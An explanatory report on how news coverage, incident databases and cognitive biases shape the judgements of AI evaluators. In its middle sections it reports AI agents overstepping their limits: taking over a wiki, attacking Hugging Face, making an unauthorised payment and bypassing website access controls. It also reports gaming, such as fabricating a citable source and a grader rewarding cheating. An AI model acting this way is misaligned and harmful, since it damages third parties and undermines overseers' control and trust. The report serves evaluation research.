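# How News Coverage and Online Discussion Influence the People Who Evaluate AI Systems

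## Who evaluates AI systems, and when a news story should change their judgement

Evaluating an artificial intelligence (AI) system means finding out what it can do, how often it fails and what harm it might cause, usually so that somebody can decide whether to release, buy, restrict or investigate it. People do much of this work, and their judgement is influenced by the AI stories they read in newspapers, see on social media and discuss with colleagues. Some of this influence is proper. A story about a failure is evidence about the system that failed, and an evaluator who ignored it would be doing the job badly. It is harder to decide how much a given story should count, and for which question, and to tell whether people give it roughly that much weight.

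### Evaluators and their tasks

An evaluator is anyone whose judgement of an AI system affects a decision. A paid rater reads two chatbot answers to the same medical question and marks the more accurate one. Before a model's release, a tester might send it several hundred requests for help breaking into a bank's computers and count how many it fulfils. A forecaster estimates the probability of a future event, such as an AI-assisted attack that cuts off a city's electricity before 2030. A road-safety regulator decides whether one filmed traffic violation by a driverless taxi justifies an investigation. Legislators who vote on AI bills and judges who rule on AI harms are also evaluators.

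*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines auditors of the most capable systems as third parties who use deep access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to assess its systems and practices against relevant standards. For example, an auditor might go through access logs to check a company's claim that only a handful of staff can copy its model.

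Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, argues that anyone who calls a system fit for purpose is predicting that it will perform acceptably in use, and that laboratory tests may be a poor guide to this. News about how a system performs in use can therefore give evaluators information that the tests did not. Brundage and colleagues note that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want serious incidents to trigger new reviews. They also want auditors to be free from commercial and political influence. These demands are compatible if an incident can start a review without determining its result.

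### Narratives, frames, anchors and availability

A narrative is an account of what AI systems are like, or of what an incident shows, that news outlets, social media users, companies or campaigners repeat. Two examples are "Chatbots make up their sources" and "Driverless cars are safer than people." A person can believe either without remembering any article it came from.

Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defines framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient, so as to promote a particular view of the problem, its cause, its moral standing or its remedy. For example, a vendor might write that its hiring tool agrees with human recruiters on 95% of applicants, while a newspaper writes that it disagrees with them on one applicant in twenty. A framing effect is the change in judgement that such a choice produces. Entman illustrates this with an experiment by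 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When told that a programme would save 200 of them, 72% of participants chose it over a gamble, but only 22% chose the same programme when told that 400 would die. Entman also cautions that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced any reader, which people often forget when they analyse news coverage.

Anchoring occurs when a number or verdict that someone has already seen pulls their later estimate towards it. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman describe spinning a wheel of fortune in front of participants and then asking them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Similarly, a forecaster who has just read a headline with a 20% chance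 of AI catastrophe in it might give a higher figure than a colleague whose headline had 1%. Unlike the number on the wheel, though, a published expert estimate may carry some information about the question, in which case moving towards it is partly reasonable.

Availability means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A tester who has read several stories about lawyers filing invented court cases may overestimate how often a model fabricates citations. Tversky and Kahneman consider this shortcut generally useful, since people recall common things more easily than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes the examples memorable. Their participants heard lists of men's and women's names and judged that the sex with the more famous names was also the more numerous, which was wrong for every list. News coverage can mislead in a similar way, because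 journalists report crashes and leave out uneventful trips. The tester needs the base rate, which is the share of all relevant cases, reported or not, in which the failure occurs. Incident databases collect reported failures, so they do not supply this rate on their own.

### What a report is worth

Bayes' rule gives the standard against which to judge all this. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

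The prior odds are the odds that the system has the fault, as the evaluator would have judged them before seeing the report. The likelihood ratio is the probability of such a report if the system has the fault, divided by the probability of such a report if it does not.

Suppose an evaluator puts the chance that a system fails a safety requirement at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. A newspaper then reports a malfunction, and such a report is three times as likely if the system fails the requirement as if it meets it. Multiplying the odds by 3 gives 3 to 9, or 1 to 3, which is a probability of 25%.

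People often neglect base rates stated as probabilities and do better with frequencies, a finding that *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) traces to work from the 1970s to the 1990s. So imagine 1,000 such systems, of which 100 fail the requirement and 900 meet it. Suppose 30 of the failing systems and 90 of the others attract a report of this kind. Of the 120 systems in the news, 30, or a quarter, fail. The report should make the evaluator much more suspicious, but the evaluator should still think the system will probably pass.

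The ratio of three is a judgement that depends on whether the journalist verified the malfunction, whether it is closely related to the requirement, and whether it happened in the same version of the system. If it happened in a different company's product, the ratio usually falls towards one. Even so, people generalise from one system's failure to others, and experiments with government algorithms have measured how much.

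In October 2025, for example, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened a preliminary investigation of Waymo's driverless taxis. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the form that opened the investigation, gives "Media Reports" as the prompt and lists a single incident in Atlanta, with no crash or injury. Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles by July and was adding about two million a week, so NHTSA reasoned from the one documented case that other similar incidents were likely. That inference is sensible, and it only had to justify a preliminary investigation, which does not require anyone to think a defect more likely than not.

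Axios then reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) that Waymo had identified a contributing software fault, and that the school district in Austin, Texas, had told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after the company said it had updated the software. In December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to change the software, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents. The school district's account of its own buses was new evidence, whereas a second newspaper's account of the Atlanta car would not have been.

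The same NTSB page describes an incident on January 12, 2026, in which a Waymo car stopped for the bus and prompted a remote human assistant to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove on. Five other passenger vehicles passed the same bus. Concluding that the system is worse than human drivers also requires a rate for human drivers.

### Wrong weight, double counting and irrelevance

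An evaluator can give a report the wrong weight. Tversky and Kahneman told participants that a group contained either 70 engineers and 30 lawyers or the reverse, then described one member in terms that fitted both professions equally. Participants put the chance that he was an engineer at 50% either way, although they used the group's proportions correctly when given no description. An evaluator who made the same mistake in the invented case would start from even odds instead of 10% and finish at 75%.

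Whether people overreact to news seems to depend on how strong the evidence is. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) had 500 participants guess from one drawn card which of two decks it came from. Participants treated very weak evidence as if it were about twice as strong as it was, and gave strong evidence too little weight. They overreacted only when the likelihood ratio was below about 1.5. The study did not test how people read about AI, but if the result carries over, readers would tend to react too little to a solid report with a likelihood ratio of three and too much to a flimsy anecdote.

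An evaluator can also go wrong by counting the same report more than once. If three outlets reprint the original story and the evaluator treats them as three independent findings, the likelihood ratio becomes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, the odds become 27 to 9, and the probability is 75% when it should be 25%. Forgetting the base rate also gives 75%, so a colleague who sees only that figure cannot tell whether the evaluator needs to include the base rate or trace the story to its source.

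*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), an attempt to estimate whether AI systems are conscious, warns of this risk in its own method, using Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. Two newspapers that rely on one wire report provide slightly better evidence than two copies of one paper, but weaker evidence than two independent investigations. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) gives a simple model for such partly dependent sources. If *n* observations all correlate with each other to degree *r*, they carry on average as much evidence as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Three reports with a correlation of one half therefore count as one and a half independent reports, which would take the invented case to about 37%.

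In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) tested whether people notice shared sources by paying participants to estimate a hidden number. One group saw four independent signals, for instance 12, 9, 10 and 0, whose average is 7.75. Another group saw the 12 and then three averages, each combining the 12 with one of the other signals. Participants in this second group could undo the averaging and recover the same 7.75, but many did not, and so counted the 12 several times. Most participants either corrected for it fully or hardly at all. When the experimenters showed people both arrangements, so that the difference stood out, the vast majority got it right. Participants could therefore do the arithmetic, but had trouble seeing that it was needed.

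The remaining fault is letting a news story affect a judgement it has no bearing on (a likelihood ratio of one). *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had carried out a cyberattack on the AI development platform Hugging Face. That matters a great deal to an auditor assessing how well OpenAI contains its models, but it should not matter to a rater checking whether an OpenAI chatbot gave the right dose of a medicine, since the rater can look the dose up. The story may reasonably make the rater check more carefully, but it is no reason to mark down an answer that passes the check.

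### Reading the experiments

One experiment on reprinted news covers most of the vocabulary needed for the research. In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Yousif, Aboody and Keil gave 240 American adults invented articles about Japan's economy. One group read four optimistic articles that cited four different experts, plus a pessimistic one. Another group read the same set, but all four optimistic articles cited the same expert. A control group, the baseline for comparison, read one article on each side. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that the economy would keep improving.

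The researchers randomly assigned what each person read, so the groups should differ on average only in their reading, and a gap between them is evidence that the reading caused it. They also preregistered the study, filing their plan before collecting data so that nobody could choose a sample size or analysis afterwards to improve the results. Readers who saw one expert repeated were 13 points above the control group and only 2 points below readers who saw four experts.

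Cohen's *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. Here the 13-point difference gave a *d* of 0.61, which implies a standard deviation of about 21 points. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At 0.61, the two groups' ratings still overlap a lot. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the repeated expert would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen control reader about two times in three.

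Later studies have given mixed support to this experiment's finding. FORRT's *The Illusion of Consensus*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records one failed attempt to repeat it. Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, showed people up to ten posts on one side of a debate about genetically modified crops. At first, repeated posts from one expert raised confidence about as much as posts from new experts. Further repeats then added nothing, while new experts continued to raise confidence. By contrast, *Social Consensus, Repetition and Belief* describes three experiments with 718 participants in which repetition raised belief whether the claim came from one source or several. It seems well established that repetition raises belief, but not that people never discount a repeated source.

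It also matters whether a study measured attitudes, scores or decisions. After a bad week of headlines, an evaluator may trust AI less and then give a system 80 points instead of 85. If the pass mark is 70, the decision stays the same, but a fall from 72 to 68 would keep a system off the market. Yousif's participants reported an attitude and made no decisions. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) write in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* that experiments can identify causes, surveys capture attitudes, and field data give evidence of behaviour in natural settings.

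Few studies have directly tested how news exposure affects professional AI evaluators, and experiments on auditing tend to test other things. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) followed 71 auditors and found that AI assistance more than tripled their successful attacks on a system, but it did not vary what the auditors had read. Research on even more basic questions is new. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) reports no known earlier work on how crowdworkers decide which cases of implicit bias in AI agents' decisions deserve priority. Audit records would be more useful if they listed the earlier evaluation results the auditors received, an item on the checklist in *Audit Cards* (2025). Without that information, nobody can later work out what might have anchored the auditors.

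Much of the evidence therefore comes from members of the public and from other professions, and how far it applies to people who evaluate AI systems is uncertain. Expertise gives some protection. Tversky and Kahneman found that people with extensive statistical training avoid elementary errors but make similar ones when they answer more intricate problems by intuition. There is little reason to expect a headline to have the same effect on an auditor with a written protocol and a week to apply it as on a rater with thirty seconds per answer.

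## How incidents become news and then evidence

Most evaluators learn about AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, from other people's accounts. Someone has to notice the incident and someone has to make it public, and then editors decide what to keep. At every stage, some incidents are lost, along with some facts about the rest, and people add their own interpretations. The entries that a risk assessor counts therefore depend on these people's decisions as well as on how often AI systems fail.

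### Noticing and disclosing

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser) took over a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on it, rebuilt the deleted pages from the edit history and published a report on September 4.

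OpenAI had known about the episode and chosen not to disclose it. It later said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. The European Union's code of practice, which OpenAI signed, sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the wiki episode fits neither category cleanly, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out. Because of the delay, the news by September was partly about OpenAI's silence, which matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on the company's reports but is little evidence of how its agents behave.

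Developers can only disclose incidents they have noticed. Martin (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* that OpenAI did not know its models had attacked Hugging Face until the platform told it weeks later. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI added four cases from June to its disclosure page in mid-October and had been unaware of three of them until August or September. In one of the four, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. Failures that affect someone else's system are presumably more likely to become known than failures that stay inside the company.

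### Headlines and retellings

OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on September 16, along with six reports. Misalignment here means behaviour that the developer did not authorise and would not have wanted. One report, "Self-generated instructions in task summaries", described an unreleased research model that had inserted unrelated instructions into 27 of the summaries it used to continue its own work. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) reproduces that report's title.

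Forlini (2026) covered the same reports in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, under a headline about a model removing the "obligation to be subservient". The model did write words to that effect, but someone who reads only the headline will not learn that the model was unreleased. Another report concerned a model that correctly answered a question about lakes by writing code, then uploaded its own file to the internet so that it could cite a web source. This incident makes a duller headline, but an evaluator checking whether a model's citations are genuine would learn more from it.

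Other outlets then retold the story. Business Standard reprinted Martin's *New York Times* article, and Khaleej Times ran one from the news agency AFP. These all go back to OpenAI's announcement, so they are not independent reports. Some outlets also changed details. OpenAI wrote that it had observed the behaviour over the previous six months, but NDTV wrote that OpenAI had released the reports over that period. IT-Online called the six cases "vulnerabilities", which to security specialists means weaknesses an attacker can exploit. These errors are small, but any of these pages could become the source for a database entry.

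### Rival explanations

Companies and their critics also try to influence how people interpret an incident. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" for itself and for the world, and said that many other developers' models would soon be as capable. This presents the attack as an industry-wide problem whose main remedy is more investment in alignment and security.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, focused on how OpenAI had trained its agents. In a September 11 essay that Forlini quotes, he argued that the scoring program had probably rewarded successful cheating, which made further cheating more likely. Both explanations are frames in Entman's sense.

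The two accounts are compatible, and OpenAI's post also discusses contributing factors. An auditor can treat Bengio's explanation as a hypothesis and check it against the training records. One of the October disclosures gives the hypothesis some support. An OpenAI model had bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data, and the automated grader did not consistently mark this as a problem.

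### How two databases use the news

The AI Incident Database is a public archive with human editors. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) puts the database's size in 2024 at more than 750 incidents and 3,000 reports about them. Editors group all reports of an event under one incident, so ten articles about the German wiki should add ten reports but only one incident. This prevents double counting as long as users count incidents rather than reports.

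*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to start from a primary document, such as a court filing, if they can, and otherwise from a well-sourced independent report, preferably one without a paywall. The editor then writes a cautious title and a description of about 500 characters. The database records public allegations without ruling on whether they are true. It normally leaves out errors that stay inside testing or have no real consequence, so the lake upload would probably not count as an incident.

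Editors never receive much of the information an evaluator would want. Paeth and colleagues say they rely mainly on media reports, legal allegations and other public disclosures, which often omit technical details or the number of people harmed. Journalists also sometimes merge several incidents into one story and leave out the details needed to separate them. Even a thoroughly documented case can be hard to count. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody can say exactly when the faulty component came into use or when the harm ended, and an editor could reasonably record one incident or one for each family.

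The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automates most of this work. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process:

1. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event.
2. Language models sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, where harm occurred, hazards, where it plausibly could, and unrelated events. The OECD gives the daily yield of incidents and hazards as about 10 in one passage and about 30 in another.
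3. Another language model writes the title, summary and severity rating from three articles, which the system picks by how highly their outlets rank in their own countries.
4. The monitor adds further articles for up to four days. After that, it is likely to mistake a new article for a separate event.

The OECD does not independently verify the articles its monitor uses. Because the model writes the summary when the entry first appears, a correction in the second week could create a second entry and leave the first unchanged. The summaries can also be confusing. The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) reports breaches at Hugging Face and another company, then adds that no agents left OpenAI's network. Both could be true if the agents attacked from inside that network, but the summary does not explain this.

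The last step is risk assessment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists external research and data among the sources for its risk assessments, along with investigations of serious incidents. An assessor who takes such data from an incident database is relying on a summary of an article about the event. Atherton and McGregor therefore want researchers to read the reports attached to an entry and to separate allegations from admissions and official findings.

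### Which risks the press covers

Journalists' interests change over time. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, used software to group the AI Incident Database's reports by topic. Robots and self-driving cars were prominent from 2015 to 2018. By 2019 attention had moved from robots to systems with wider social effects, such as predictive policing, and in 2023 reports about ChatGPT and other generative AI surged. The database took in fewer reports in 2022, but Chen and colleagues attribute this to a limitation in data collection, so the drop doesn't show that 2022 was a safer year.

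The OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends* reports that the number of incidents in the OECD's monitor is rising, but their share of all AI-related news events is stable. Some of the rise may therefore reflect the growth of AI news in general. The stable share does not show that AI systems fail at a constant rate, because it compares incidents with news events, not with how often the systems are used.

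Coverage also varies with country and politics. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 31,252 English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used the language model GPT-4o to summarise the negative effects of AI reported in each article, which produced 36,793 effects from 12,385 articles. The model then sorted these effects into seven risk categories. On a sample of 300 effects, its sorting closely matched the researchers' own, with an F1 score (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms) of 0.90 out of 1.

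Socioeconomic and environmental risks appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles and 25.1% of the Israeli ones. Malicious use appeared in 38.6% of the Australian articles and 31.1% of the American ones. Privacy and security was the only category without a statistically significant difference between countries.

The researchers compared US outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Discrimination and toxicity appeared in 36.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 24.9% of those from left-leaning ones. An assessor who looked only at the category totals would miss that the two sides had different concerns. Right-leaning outlets wrote about an image generator that depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour, while left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage algorithms that discriminated against applicants of colour.

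The right-leaning group made up 5.8% of the 7,893 American articles, or about 460. The researchers could download only 17.5% of the articles they had identified, since many were missing or behind paywalls. The study measured what outlets published, so it cannot show whether the differences changed any evaluator's judgement.

### Why a count of stories is not a failure rate

A simple formula connects the number of stories with the failure rate:

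expected stories = uses × failure rate × chance that a failure is reported

Suppose people use two invented systems a million times each, and each reported failure produces one story. System A fails once in 10,000 uses, and 20% of its failures reach the press. System B fails once in 2,500 uses, but only 2% of its failures reach the press. The last row shows system B after its developer starts publishing failures, which makes 20% of them public.

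| System | Failures | Share reported | Expected stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| B | 400 | 2% | 8 |
| B, after more disclosure | 400 | 20% | 80 |

System B fails four times as often as System A but at first gets fewer than half as many news stories. When System B's developer becomes more open, the number of stories rises tenfold, although the system has not changed. To estimate failure rates from story counts, an evaluator needs to know how often each system is used and how likely its failures are to be reported, but incident databases provide neither.

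Some incidents are much more likely to be reported than others. Atherton and McGregor expect their database to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting, and to underrepresent harms inside private organisations. They warn against using incident counts to compare safety without a sound measure of exposure. A company may have a high count simply because it sells many products.

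### When disclosure makes a company look worse

The 2026 disclosures show why incident counts are not a reliable way to rank companies on safety. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used an AI agent to search public documents for incidents. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 from Anthropic's recent system cards, the documents that a developer publishes about a new model, and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. These counts depend on what each company chose to write down, so they don't show that Anthropic's safety record is seven times worse than OpenAI's. METR also cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

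By October 16, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents. Under OpenAI's new policy, an incident can be listed even if it harmed no one and is not part of a pattern, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026). The count will therefore tend to rise even if the models do not get worse. Forlini reports that most of the 19 happened in May or June, so a chart by date of publication would wrongly show a wave of misbehaviour in the autumn. OpenAI warned that its reports do not reflect how often misalignment occurs, and ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the warning in full.

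A developer that publishes nothing may have an incident count of zero, and evaluators who reward it for that would give every other developer a reason to publish less. But a long list of disclosures does not prove that a company is open, since OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after third parties had made them public.

### What news-based records are good for

The databases are still useful because they contain harms that developers' own tests miss. Allaham and colleagues point out that journalists are independent of the companies and can uncover effects that conflict with corporate goals. Their examples include investigations of the Dutch benefits scandal and of COMPAS, an American algorithm for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. They also argue that assessments centred on the technology tend to overlook risks that arise from how people and institutions use it. The events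 of 2026 support the case for outside reporting. Hugging Face had to tell OpenAI about the attack, and outside researchers exposed the wiki episode.

Selection effects make a count of incidents unreliable, but they matter much less for a single well-documented report, which shows that a failure can happen no matter how the report came to light. A tester who reads about the lake upload can ask a model 1,000 questions that request a web source and count how often it cites a file it uploaded itself. This gives a failure rate for those questions, which news stories could not provide.

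## How one reported failure changes judgements of other AI systems

People who read that one AI system has failed often expect other AI systems to fail too. This inference, called transference, matters to evaluators because the system they are judging is seldom the one in the news. An auditor might read that one company's hiring tool rejected qualified women, then start testing a competitor's tool the next day. How much the story should change the auditor's expectations depends on what the two tools have in common, which news stories rarely mention.

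### Algorithms and clerks

Most of the evidence comes from *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023), which reports 13 preregistered experiments with 3,724 participants on failures in public services. In Study 1a, participants read an article adapted from The Verge about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy. The state had allotted her 56 hours of home care a week, and a recalculation cut this to 32. Half the participants read that an algorithm had cut her hours, as really happened, and half read that a person had. The first group then rated how likely an algorithm employed by Kentucky was to make wrong calculations, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). The second group rated a person employed by Kentucky.

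Studies 1b and 1c used other adapted articles and other kinds of participants:

| Study | Participants | Failure in the article | Rating of another algorithm | Rating of another person | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 205 online workers | Home-care hours in Arkansas | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| 1b | 300 people matched to the US population | Benefit payments in the UK | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| 1c | 202 people trained or working in computing or technology | Fraud accusations in Michigan | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |

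A *d* of 0.35 means that a randomly chosen reader of the algorithm story would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the clerk story about 60% of the time. The gap was just as large among the technology workers. Of the participants in these experiments, they are the most similar to professional evaluators, although some of them may never have audited anything.

These three experiments show that people expect more trouble from a second algorithm than from a second clerk. None of them included a group that read no article, so they don't show how much of this difference the news caused. Someone who already thought algorithms handle benefits worse than clerks could have given the same ratings without reading anything.

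Study 2 addressed part of this problem by giving all 502 participants the same base rate, which should have brought their expectations closer together. Longoni and colleagues told them that between 35% and 40% of unemployment benefit calculations are inaccurate, and then that most of the calculations by Michigan's algorithm, or by a person there, had been wrong. The gap persisted, with scores of 5.44 for another state's algorithm and 4.77 for another state's employee. However, the base rate covered all calculations, so participants could still have believed that algorithms caused more than their share of the errors.

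### Why people generalise from algorithms

The researchers argue that this happens because people think algorithms are all much the same. After rating the second system in Study 2, participants rated how similar the algorithms, or people, doing such work across the country were to one another. Algorithms scored 5.60 out of 7 and people 4.46. The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Perceived similarity accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap, and the remaining 0.19 was not statistically significant. However, participants answered the similarity questions straight after rating the system, so some may have chosen answers that fitted their rating.

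Participants also took a 16-question test on AI and algorithms and scored just under 10 on average. High scorers showed the same gap as low scorers. This is less surprising given that knowing how algorithms work in general does not tell anyone whether Michigan and Arkansas bought theirs from the same company.

Study 3 tested the explanation more directly. Half of its 403 participants read an extra note saying that different states use different contractors, so their algorithms have very little in common. The note lowered the second algorithm's rating from 5.28 to 4.64 and left the second person's almost unchanged (4.39 without it, 4.45 with it). With the note, the difference between the algorithm's and the person's ratings was not statistically significant. This result also partly addresses a weakness of the earlier experiments, because participants who simply disliked algorithms would have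 had no reason to change their rating on learning that the contractors differed. However, the note was unusually blunt in telling readers that these algorithms would be hard to group together, which is nearly the conclusion the researchers were testing for.

Attitudes to technology seem to matter more than knowledge of it. In Study 4, 400 people first rated their agreement with statements such as "Technology always seems to fail at the worst possible time". The more uncomfortable they were with new technology, the larger the gap between their ratings of algorithms and people. There was no reliable gap among people who scored below 3.17 on the five-point discomfort scale. The average score was 3.41, so the gap appeared even at an average level of discomfort.

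In another experiment, with 299 participants, Longoni and colleagues compared blaming an algorithm with blaming a brand. Participants who read about a failing algorithm rated the likelihood that another algorithm would fail at 5.14, while those who read about a failing brand rated the likelihood that another brand would fail at only 4.21. The second group mostly assumed that people had made the brand's decisions. If this carries over to real headlines, "Algorithm wrongly denies benefits" may do more damage to the reputation of unrelated systems than a headline that names the company responsible.

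Study 5 looked at human oversight. All 304 participants read about a failure in Michigan and then imagined a system in Ohio. They gave an algorithm that made the final decision 5.39, a person 4.60, and an algorithm that assisted a person 4.30. The last group judged a different arrangement, in which a person could catch the algorithm's mistakes, so they may have generalised just as much about the algorithm and trusted the person to correct it. The result therefore doesn't show that oversight prevents transference. An evaluator should check whether that trust is justified, since the person can also be wrong, as Waymo's remote assistant was about the school bus.

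Transference may also affect what people do. In Study 6b, 201 parents and expectant parents read about a failure by either an algorithm or a person in calculating welfare payments for families. Those who read about an algorithm said they would be less likely to apply for the payments if their own state used one. They averaged 3.97 on a scale where 7 meant unlikely to apply, compared with 2.93 for those who read about a person. The question was hypothetical and didn't measure actual applications.

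### When an assistant misbehaves on purpose

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) included a comparison that Studies 1a to 1c lacked. Some participants read about an assistant that deliberately downloaded malicious software onto its employer's equipment so that it could blame the damage for its late work. Others read about an assistant that followed standard procedure to download ordinary software. The difference between the two groups therefore measures the effect of reading about the misdeed. The assistant that downloaded malicious software is much more like the OpenAI agents that attacked other companies' systems in 2026 than like a program that miscalculates benefits.

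In the first experiment, about 720 Americans read about either a chatbot assistant or a human one, then rated from 1 to 7 how likely assistants of that kind were to do various immoral things. Reading that the assistant had done something immoral raised the average rating for chatbot assistants from 2.74 to 3.93 and for human assistants from 2.67 to 3.49, so people generalised from one assistant's misdeed in both cases. The increase was larger for chatbots, but the difference was not statistically significant.

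The results diverged in the second experiment, which had 684 participants. The assistant now had a name, Ezal, and participants rated AIs in general and humans in general. A misdeed by an AI raised the rating of AIs from 2.51 to 3.61. A misdeed by a human left the rating of humans almost unchanged, at 4.15 against 4.05. Because Manoli and colleagues named the assistant, widened the group and asked everybody about both AIs and humans in the same experiment, they cannot tell which change stopped people from generalising about humans.

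They call the result a double standard and say that participants judged AIs more harshly as a group. The change in the ratings supports this, but even after reading about the malicious AI, participants thought AIs in general were less likely to behave immorally than humans in general.

The difference may also be reasonable if people have less experience with AI systems than with other people. Suppose someone has dealt with 10 AI systems and 1,000 people, and 20% of each behaved badly. One more bad case raises the rate for AI to 3 in 11, or about 27%, but the rate for people only to 201 in 1,001, which is still about 20%. Someone with little experience of AI should therefore change their view more after one story about an AI system than after one about a person. Manoli and colleagues also suggest that people lack the experience to have settled views of AI, though they did not test this. If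 this explanation is right, an evaluator who has tested hundreds of systems should react less to a single headline than the participants did.

### Which failures weigh most

In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, Banks (2025) interviewed 28 non-experts. Only about a third brought up bad behaviour when discussing AI language models in general, but participants raised it much more readily when they looked at specific examples. Some kinds of failure also affect people's judgements more than others, and those that seem stupid by human standards have a large effect.

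Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, explain this by assuming that people project human difficulty onto AI:

perceived difficulty for AI = *λ* × difficulty for humans + (1 − *λ*) × actual difficulty for AI

Here *λ* ranges from 0, for someone who ignores how hard tasks are for people when judging the AI, to 1, for someone who assumes that whatever is hard for people is also hard for the AI.

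A teacher is right to worry more about a student's mistake on an easy sum than on a hard problem. Suppose a strong student gets an easy sum wrong 1% of the time and a weak student 20% of the time. A wrong answer is then evidence that the student is weak, with a likelihood ratio of 20. On a hard problem, the strong student fails 50% of the time and the weak one 90%, so the ratio is only 1.8. An evaluator who reasons this way about an AI will be misled if its errors have nothing to do with what people find easy.

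In August 2023, Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 school mathematics questions to ChatGPT 3.5. It answered 82% correctly, and its errors were no more common on the questions that people found hard. The result is out of date for mathematics, but it allowed a clean test of how people generalise from a failure. The 911 people who predicted its performance expected it to get about 90% of the easiest questions right and about 65% of the hardest. After seeing it fail once, people lowered their expectations more if the question was easy for humans. The easy and hard failures differed by about 68 points on a 100-point scale of human difficulty, and the researchers estimated that an easy failure lowered expectations by about five percentage points more than a hard one.

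Dreyfuss and Raux found a larger effect outside the laboratory, with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions by picking from a stock of answers that people have checked. Sometimes it picks the answer to the wrong question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, for instance, it might explain where in the car to install the seat, or recommend a brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but the second is more absurd. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents real exchanges in which Dewey had failed. Afterwards, 49% of those who saw the more reasonable failures chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the absurd ones. Only 3.3% and 1.3%, respectively, went on to use it. Most of Dewey's answers are very useful, and an absurd mismatch is weak evidence about the rest.

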